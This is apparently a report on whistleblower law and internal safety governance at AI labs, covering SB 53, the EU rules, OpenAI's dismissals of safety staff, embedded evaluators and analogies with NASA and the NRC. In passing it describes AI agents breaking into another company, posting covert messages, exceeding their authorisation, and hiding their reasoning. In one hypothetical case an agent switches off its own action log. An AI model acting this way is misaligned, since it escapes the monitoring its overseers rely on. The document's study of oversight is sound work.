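These findings apply only partly to a researcher who warns that an AI system may become dangerous. A report of fraud concerns something that has already happened, and an investigator can check it against documents and a legal definition. When a researcher forecasts danger, managers may know the same facts but think the danger less likely, and no audit would settle who is right. Stubben and Welch could compare reports with later lawsuits because companies are often sued, but there are no past cases against which to compare warnings of a catastrophe that has never happened.

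Research on employee voice probably carries over better, at least in the direction of its findings. A warning that a launch should stop counts as prohibitive voice, challenges management's plans and would cost money to heed, so managers have several reasons to resist it. But the studies mostly concern ordinary workplaces, where the boss doesn't share the worry, whereas Anthropic's chief executive has publicly agreed with much of it.

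Engineers who forecast risks also have trouble earning a reputation for being right. Suppose an engineer correctly warns that each of five launches has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. There is a 59% chance that all five go well (0.9⁵), in which case the engineer looks like someone who raises false alarms. Much the same happened with warnings about the space shuttle's O-rings.

A claim that somebody can check is still valuable outside fraud cases. To get OpenAI's new model a safety review, Murati only had to check Altman's claim that the lawyers had exempted the model, not prove that it was dangerous.

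## What protects staff who report a danger?

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken the law. An engineer who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often has no violation to report, because few laws forbid releasing a dangerous model. In most American jobs, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, so firing the engineer may also be legal.

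Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe American whistleblower protection as a patchwork. One law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule, but it doesn't cover staff at private companies. The laws that do cover them generally protect only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York's is an exception.

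Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and told a government body. Employees did raise a similar concern inside the company, according to a letter from House Democrats that cites the New York Times and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The letter says that two employees warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

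### "A Right to Warn" and the securities complaint

In June 2024, soon after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary protections were insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". They asked AI companies for four commitments:

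1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and don't punish critics by taking away pay they have already earned.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

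Companies had the most to lose from the letter's fourth principle. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, tried to limit that loss by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he defines trade secrets as information that another organisation could use to copy a system. Other confidential information includes internal discussions, and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. The distinction works well for a fact such as "the company skipped a test", but less well when the danger lies in the design itself, because explaining why a model is hard to monitor may reveal how it works.

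The next month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that they wanted an immediate investigation. They alleged that the agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids anyone, including private companies, to obstruct a person who wants to report a possible securities violation.

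The complaint was clever because it didn't require anyone to prove that AI was dangerous. If the contracts said what the whistleblowers alleged, the contracts alone could break the rule. But the rule protects only reports about securities violations, so it would cover a report about a dangerous model only if the company had misled investors about it. The SEC is not known to have taken action against OpenAI over the complaint.

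Senator Chuck Grassley took up the complaint in a letter, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). A group of senators noted in the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* that OpenAI required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation, and asked whether it followed these practices itself.

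That October OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. The grade for this outcome is "changed wording or procedure". The letter, the complaint, the senators' involvement and the scandal over exit agreements all came within a few months, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### The laws in December 2026

California has since passed a whistleblower law for AI developers, and the European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to AI. A bill in Congress would go further than either in protecting staff who report dangers that break no law.

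| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors and others with a work connection | Employees, with contractors included in the 2026 amendment |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | A substantial and specific danger, or a breach of the law |
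| To whom | Managers, colleagues able to investigate, the state Attorney General, federal authorities | The company, public authorities and, under conditions, the public | The company, federal agencies, Congress |
| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief, under each country's law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Not law |

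California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets a high threshold. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the employee must be concerned about a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision.

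Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that SB 53 defines covered employees too narrowly. It covers only those responsible for handling the risk of "critical safety incidents", which include injuries caused by losing control of a model. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic and had no known safety role, might not have qualified. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and sees an alarming test result might not qualify either. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law, so it could still protect both of them if they reported a breach of SB 53.

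The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside evaluators receive no protection, and that companies don't have to report catastrophic dangers of this kind to the state's emergency office, which leaves much of the reporting to "an unclearly-defined subset of employees". In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch agree that the protections look inadequate as written, but think the state could make up for much of this by interpreting them generously.

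SB 53's list of recipients for employee reports, reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes neither the public nor the press, so Tech Policy Press is wrong to describe the law as protecting employees who warn the public. A judge can order a company to stop retaliating and, according to the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers*, can award legal fees to an employee who wins. These remedies are limited, but Tech Policy Press is also wrong to say that the law lacks a proper set of them.

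SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the company would have fired the person anyway, the company would win under the usual civil standard of "more likely than not". "Clear and convincing" has no official number, but lawyers often put it at around 75%, and by that measure the company would lose.

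The European rules apply to far more people. The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, and the AI Act extended it to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. To be protected, staff need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true and shows a breach. In a dispute over retaliation, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Staff can go public if an authority fails to act within the time limit, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

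The directive still covers only breaches, but the AI Act makes more dangers count as breaches than American law does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health and safety. An employee who thinks a release is reckless can therefore often argue that the company has breached this duty.

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal because it protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to take such disputes to private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons put nearly identical protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. A broader draft, the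 Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these is known to have become law by early December.

Three members of the House introduced the newest federal proposal on 9 October 2026, a bill for whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) describes it as protecting people who disclose "wrongdoing". The commission polices deceptive business practices, so the bill might help an employee whose company had lied about a model's safety. It would probably help less if the company had been honest about a danger and released the model anyway.

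### One release and five possible disclosures

Suppose Lena tests models for dangerous abilities at a large lab in San Francisco. She finds that a model due for release on Friday can guide an untrained person through most of the work of making a biological weapon. Her managers read the results, judge the safeguards good enough and approve the launch. They have followed the company's published safety policy and the release is lawful, but Lena still thinks it could kill thousands of people.

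| If Lena tells... | SB 53 | The federal bill, if passed | EU rules, if she worked in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act |
| A government agency | Protected if it is federal or the state Attorney General | Protected if it is federal | Protected on the same condition, if the agency handles such reports |
| A member of Congress | Unclear | Protected | Not covered |
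| An outside safety organisation | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only for a suspected breach, and only in an emergency or after other channels fail |

SB 53 works reasonably well for Lena because she is responsible for this kind of risk and the law's list includes help with biological weapons. In Paris, she could reasonably suspect a breach of her managers' duty to reduce systemic risk if they had ignored her results. Her case would be weaker if they had studied the results carefully and come to a different judgement.

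Lena would have less protection under SB 53 if the model were harmless in a laboratory but encouraged some distressed users to injure themselves. If it had ten million users and seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, 100 people would be hurt. That is twice SB 53's threshold, but the law's definition would probably not cover these injuries because they would happen in 100 separate incidents. The federal bill and New York's law have no such threshold. If Lena worked in New York, the state's law would protect her for reporting the danger to a supervisor or a public body, though she would normally have to try telling her employer before going to a public body.

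Even a protected report may not affect Friday's launch. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General block a release because an employee thinks it is dangerous. Whistleblower laws reduce the personal risk of speaking up, but they don't give staff the authority to decide on a release. In Lena's case, the managers who have that authority have already heard her argument.

### What the labs promise their own staff

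Company policies could protect more than the law requires, including disclosures to outside experts. The published promises from three of the largest labs differ most in what they cover:

| | OpenAI, policy on raising concerns (2024) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | Google, Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Breaches of law or company policy, and other concerns | Breaches of the safety policy itself | Breaches of law, the code or company policy |
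| Anonymity | Yes, through a hotline | Yes | Yes, through a helpline |
| Who investigates | The company | The company, with board members stepping in if the report is about the officer in charge | The company |
| Appeal to someone independent | None known | None known | None known |
| Outside disclosure | Recognises the right to go to government agencies | Promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop public safety criticism | No special promise about AI risks known |
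| Published figures on use | None known | None known | None known |

A channel for reporting breaches of a safety policy has the same gap as the law. An employee can use it if she thinks managers ignored the policy, but if she thinks the policy itself permits something dangerous, she has no breach to report. Anthropic's promise about public criticism helps more in the second case because it doesn't depend on anyone having broken a rule, though it still doesn't allow her to publish confidential test results.

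SB 53 has raised the minimum protection that large developers must give staff. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that these developers need an anonymous internal reporting process for covered employees, and must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Employers must also tell staff their rights every year. These rules meet part of the second request in the 2024 letter, but not the part about an independent organisation. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of the staff reports it has reviewed, which should give outsiders their first regular figures, though not on reports that stay inside a company.

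The companies' promises are hardest to test when an employee who raised a concern is dismissed for a different stated reason. In early 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. The timing of her dismissal is consistent both with retaliation and with the company's charge being true.

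### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

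The inquiry that led to the dismissals reportedly began with a story The Information published on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve its performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the story as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that the security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation. According to Constantin, the company found that their chats with Greenblatt had disappearing messages turned on.

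OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. OpenAI did not publish the details.

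The researchers answered on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They said they were not the source of the leak and had no reason to be, because the article had damaged their own efforts to get AI companies to limit designs that nobody can monitor. Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
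- Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been granted access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about the work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

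The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was making up its internal policies as it went along. They write that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies as they then stood, which is a claim of good faith and could be true even if he broke one. The researchers also say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. But on Saunders's broad definition, any unpublished fact about the company is confidential, and it is hard to see how anyone could investigate a break-in with METR without sharing some. The dispute may therefore be about what the three had permission to share.

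Disappearing messages make this harder to settle. Many people use them for ordinary privacy, so using them is poor evidence of a leak. But once the messages are gone, the researchers can't show that they were harmless. OpenAI also had a reason to be strict, since the dismissals came only weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Even in a genuine security investigation, though, management can be harshest with people whose views annoy it, and the three researchers had campaigned inside the company to keep its models open to outside scrutiny.

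If Balesni has messages in which executives approved his outside work, the charge against him looks much weaker. The charge looks much stronger if the security team found restricted designs in material that any of the three sent to Greenblatt. OpenAI holds most of this evidence.

OpenAI had fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on a similar charge, an alleged leak, in April 2024. By his account, which *OpenAI #8* relays, he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers and had removed the confidential parts first. He said the company objected to a single line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028.

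On 29 October 2026 twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman about the three researchers, calling them "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and sent eleven sets of questions to answer by 13 November. The label doesn't quite fit the researchers' own account, because they deny exposing anything and say they were doing their jobs with outside organisations, as the company had asked.

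SB 53 may not help them much. If OpenAI fired them for arguing with managers about monitoring, they could have a claim, but only if the danger they described met the law's definition of catastrophic. If it fired them for what they told METR or Greenblatt, their claim would be weaker, because the law's list of protected recipients doesn't include the outside experts with whom safety researchers most often discuss such dangers.

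The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access, and not to make its models harder to monitor. Clear rules for employees would be useful whoever is right about the dismissals. If employees don't know what is allowed, they will avoid even permitted contact with outside organisations, which will slow the investigation of the next incident. The company has continued to defend the firings, so the grade for now is "no change".

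### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

In 2020, Google's best-known AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, ran a team together. Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, covering their energy use, the biases in their training data and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

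Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if she wasn't told, she would discuss a date for leaving. She also sent an email to an internal group that sharply criticised the company's record on diversity. In December Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately, and said the email was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran the research division, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

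Mitchell then searched her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. As in the 2026 dismissals, the company accused the employee of mishandling information, and the employee's supporters thought the real reason was dissent.

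More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter about Gebru. Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust her departure had caused, and the company promised to set clearer rules for reviewing research and to handle departures more carefully. Neither woman got her job back, so the grade is "changed wording or procedure".

The new laws would have done little to protect Gebru. The paper described real harms, but nothing close to 50 deaths in one incident, and submitting it to a conference is not a report to an authority. Mitchell was gathering evidence of possible discrimination, which is illegal, so the law would have protected a complaint to a regulator. Breaking company rules to collect the evidence is riskier. The EU directive protects people who obtain information this way, unless doing so is itself a crime, but SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

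Outsiders could judge part of Google's case because Gebru's co-authors published the paper in March 2021. It drew mostly on published research and contained no obvious trade secrets, which made it hard to believe that Google had needed to keep it from the public.

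## Which internal arrangements give staff a say before release?

Employees who need whistleblower law have usually failed to persuade the company internally. Before a release, internal objections go through the officers, committees and directors who review the model. Staff at the largest labs produce most of the evidence these reviewers see, but have almost no authority to delay a release themselves.

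### Who can stop a release

Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adopted in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews tests of a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he names, decides. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors above him, can halt a release.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the senior employee in charge of the safety policy, approved releases and informed the board. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July is built around Risk Reports and includes external review. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these reports explain why the company is going ahead. If the reasons rest partly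 on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what rival models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

The trust is Anthropic's most unusual body. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* reproduces its original description, in which five trustees with no financial interest in the company would elect a majority of the board within four years.

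Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets danger levels for its models. If a model reaches one, the company can put it on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a written case that the model is safe enough. The bodies Google has named include a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council.

| Body | Decides or advises | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it | Can staff reach it directly? |
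|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive | Those who prepare its evidence can; no general right known |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides | The board | The board and its safety committee | Informally |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Presumably the full board | No published route known |
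| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide | The board appoints the chief executive, and the company names the officer | The board | Yes, anonymously, about breaches of the policy |
| Anthropic's board | Must approve cases that rely on marginal risk | Stockholders and the trust | The trust, which must also approve | If the report is about the officer |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve the same cases | The existing trustees | A large supermajority of stockholders can change its powers | None known |
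| Google DeepMind's councils | Accept or reject the safety case | Management | Not published | None known |

In all these arrangements, the right to decide belongs to executives, directors or trustees. Staff still have some influence, because directors can act only on what people tell them.

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated comparison of 15 outlets' coverage, found reports that researchers had raised the concerns. The case is the best recent evidence that staff can affect a release through the ordinary process, without a petition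 or resignation. It counts as a "withdrawal" for that version, but OpenAI could still fix the problem and release a successor, which would make it a delay.

The cancellation is weaker evidence of which body had the power, because outsiders could not have distinguished advice that Altman accepted from an order by the directors. OpenAI also had strong reason to be careful about a model that exceeded its authorisation, since its agents had broken into other companies two months earlier. Without such a recent incident, the same researchers might have got a different decision.

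Even Congress has trouble finding out how these decisions are made. After OpenAI replied to the House Democrats' letter about the dismissed researchers, Representative Casar's office followed up to ask who at the company had given the models involved a risk level under the Preparedness Framework, which level they chose and when, and whether OpenAI had its safeguards ready before testing started.

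### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

Other hazardous industries have spent decades on the same problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power stations, has had a formal procedure for differing professional opinions since 1980. It works like this:

1. An employee describes in writing the agency's position, the objection to it, and what could happen if the agency ignores the objection.
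2. Managers appoint a panel, usually of three people. One comes from a list of names that the employee suggests.
3. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides.
4. The employee can appeal to the top of the agency.

The procedure guarantees an answer from people outside the employee's chain of command, but not a delay, because the agency's existing decision normally stands during the review. A separate procedure, non-concurrence, applies earlier. An employee asked to sign off on a document can refuse and give written reasons, which go with the document to the manager who has to approve it.

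Two cases show how an objection can turn out. Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned in 1991 that the agency was letting plants run with cracked steam-generator tubes that might leak badly in an accident. An expert committee reviewed his concerns and found in 2001 that several had merit and needed more research. Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could survive stronger earthquakes from nearby faults. A panel disagreed, the agency rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running.

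Hopenfeld, who was partly right, waited ten years, while Peck got a reasoned answer in about one. A year is fast for a regulator but too slow for a lab that releases a model every few months. The NRC also studied reprisals in 2018 and found that some employees who had used its procedures believed that doing so had damaged their careers. Others kept quiet because they feared the same. These beliefs may be wrong in particular cases, but they still deter people from using the procedures.

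### Independent engineers at NASA

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers cancelled the request. He drafted an email reminding them of the safety posters around the building that read "If it's not safe, say so", but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its way home and all seven astronauts died. NASA had for years told its engineers to speak up, but Rocha later said he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command.

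The accident board recommended moving the decision to an independent technical authority, which would own the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. The authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and its money would come from headquarters instead of the shuttle programme. NASA set this up under its chief engineer in 2005 and soon spread the authority among senior engineers at its centres. Programme managers now need these engineers' agreement for an exception, and disputes can go as far as the agency's head, the Administrator.

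One of the two launches that tested the new arrangement was the shuttle flight of July 2006. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned parts of the fuel tank's foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections in writing but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well.

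In early 2009, engineers were worried about a valve that had broken on the previous shuttle flight. NASA delayed the next launch several times, by about a month in all, for more tests. Managers wanted evidence that the valve was safe, whereas managers on the eve of the Challenger launch had wanted proof that the seals were unsafe.

The independent engineers had the same formal standing in 2006 and 2009, so standing alone can't explain why they got a delay only in 2009. In 2006, Griffin was under pressure to finish the space station before the shuttle retired, and he had a fallback for the crew. But the arrangement made it very hard for him to be unaware that his experts objected, something William Lucas's engineers did not achieve in 1986.

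### The right to stop work

Stop-work authority goes furthest, because any worker on a site can halt a job that looks unsafe. Work restarts when a supervisor has dealt with the problem. Oil, construction and nuclear companies commonly promise workers this authority.

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, had the authority to stop work on 20 April 2010. They were finishing a well, and a test of whether it was sealed gave an abnormal pressure reading. The men in charge accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on. Gas reached the rig that evening and exploded, killing eleven people. In a survey on the rig a few weeks earlier, only about half the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal. But fear probably wasn't the main problem that night, since people who thought the job was going well had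 no reason to stop it.

American regulators made stop-work authority compulsory offshore in 2013. It suits dangers that a worker can see, such as a frayed cable, and jobs that can restart within the hour. A worrying result from a model's safety tests is more like an ambiguous pressure reading, because people have to agree on what it means before they know whether anything needs to stop.

Some AI work does resemble the frayed cable. An engineer who sees an agent leave its test environment could reasonably have the right to stop the test at once. But that right would help only if someone noticed. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks.

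### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Labs have long let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI, for example, gave independent laboratories early versions of GPT-5 to test for dangerous abilities. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking a nearly finished model is too late, because the July break-in arose much earlier in development and a lab may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats internal use as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring.

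Staff may therefore get a say before release but after the decision that mattered. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company during development, are meant to solve this. Senator Blumenthal's letter of 9 September also asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see in their audit of the break-in. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Amodei made a similar promise for Anthropic.

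Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
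| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
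| Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings | Problems that arise during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

An employee can read the company's internal messages and ask any colleague a question, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can use OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

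Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides each request for more access, and can redact confidential material. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce takes no payment, controls what its report concludes, and will reveal which requests OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take complaints there directly. This gives Transluce a written route to the directors who can halt a release, while OpenAI's own researchers have no such route that is publicly known.

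Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors, particularly as nobody forced it to invite them, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. That conclusion seems right, because OpenAI didn't mention the pledge when it announced the programme, and it presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

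In the first week of December, Apollo complained that it was getting less access than the announcement had promised. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI plans to widen the access later. But Apollo had agreed to find out, among other things, whether models misbehave when OpenAI's staff use them, and it can't learn that from part of one training run. Nightingale, another AI safety group, also thought the access was too limited for the questions Apollo was supposed to answer. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes,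 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms didn't meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the limits on its work is one part of the arrangement that has worked. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential, and the public knew about the dispute less than three weeks after the announcement. An employee who complained on social media about access to a model would be taking a much bigger risk, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

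None of the four assessors can delay a release. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that such programmes "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. The clearest effect so far has been on public debate. According to NPR, METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. No lab is known to have changed a release because of an embedded evaluator, though the programmes are only weeks old.

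### A concern with two weeks to go

Suppose a lab plans to release a coding agent in two weeks. On Monday an engineer called Omar finds that in 3 of 400 test runs, the agent switched off the log of its actions. His manager suspects a fault in the test and has it run another 100 times. The agent leaves the log on in all of them.

That result offers limited reassurance, because if the agent switches off its log in 0.75% of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 47% chance of showing no cases (0.9925¹⁰⁰). The lab would need about 400 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At that rate, if customers start a million runs a day, the agent will switch off its log about 7,500 times a day.

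Omar first goes to the lab's advisory committee. The chair puts him on Friday's agenda, and the committee asks for a larger test, which takes until the following Thursday and finds two more cases. Four of the seven members now favour launching with extra monitoring, and three want to wait. The chair sends the chief executive one line saying that the committee recommends launch with monitoring. The model goes out on Monday. The chair could also have left Omar off the agenda, and the chief executive could have rejected a unanimous vote to wait. The NRC's non-concurrence rule would have helped by getting the three members' reasons to the chief executive in their own words.

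Suppose he tries the directors' safety committee, which has the power to delay the launch but no published way for him to contact it. The company's hotline opens an investigation that will take a month, and the summaries that California's SB 53 requires for directors come once a quarter. If a director hears about the problem, she can call a meeting for the second Wednesday. Managers will present the evidence, and the directors, who have other jobs, may want an independent opinion before they halt a launch worth a lot of money.

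The outcome then depends on the default. If the launch goes ahead unless the directors stop it, waiting for advice has the same effect as consenting. If the launch needs their signature, waiting delays it. A company could change this default without giving its directors new powers or adding anyone to the committee.

The outside evaluator is on site, but Omar isn't on the list of approved employees. Under terms like Apollo's, the evaluator must tell the company before discussing anything of substance with him, so he has to give up his privacy or drop the matter. If he goes ahead, the evaluator may find that its contract covers a different model. It asks for access on Wednesday, gets an answer the following Tuesday, and confirms the fault by Friday. It can then repeat what Omar said, because the terms allow this once the evaluator has established it independently or the company has formally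 confirmed it. But the evaluator can't stop Monday's launch, and the company has time to respond before anything appears in public.

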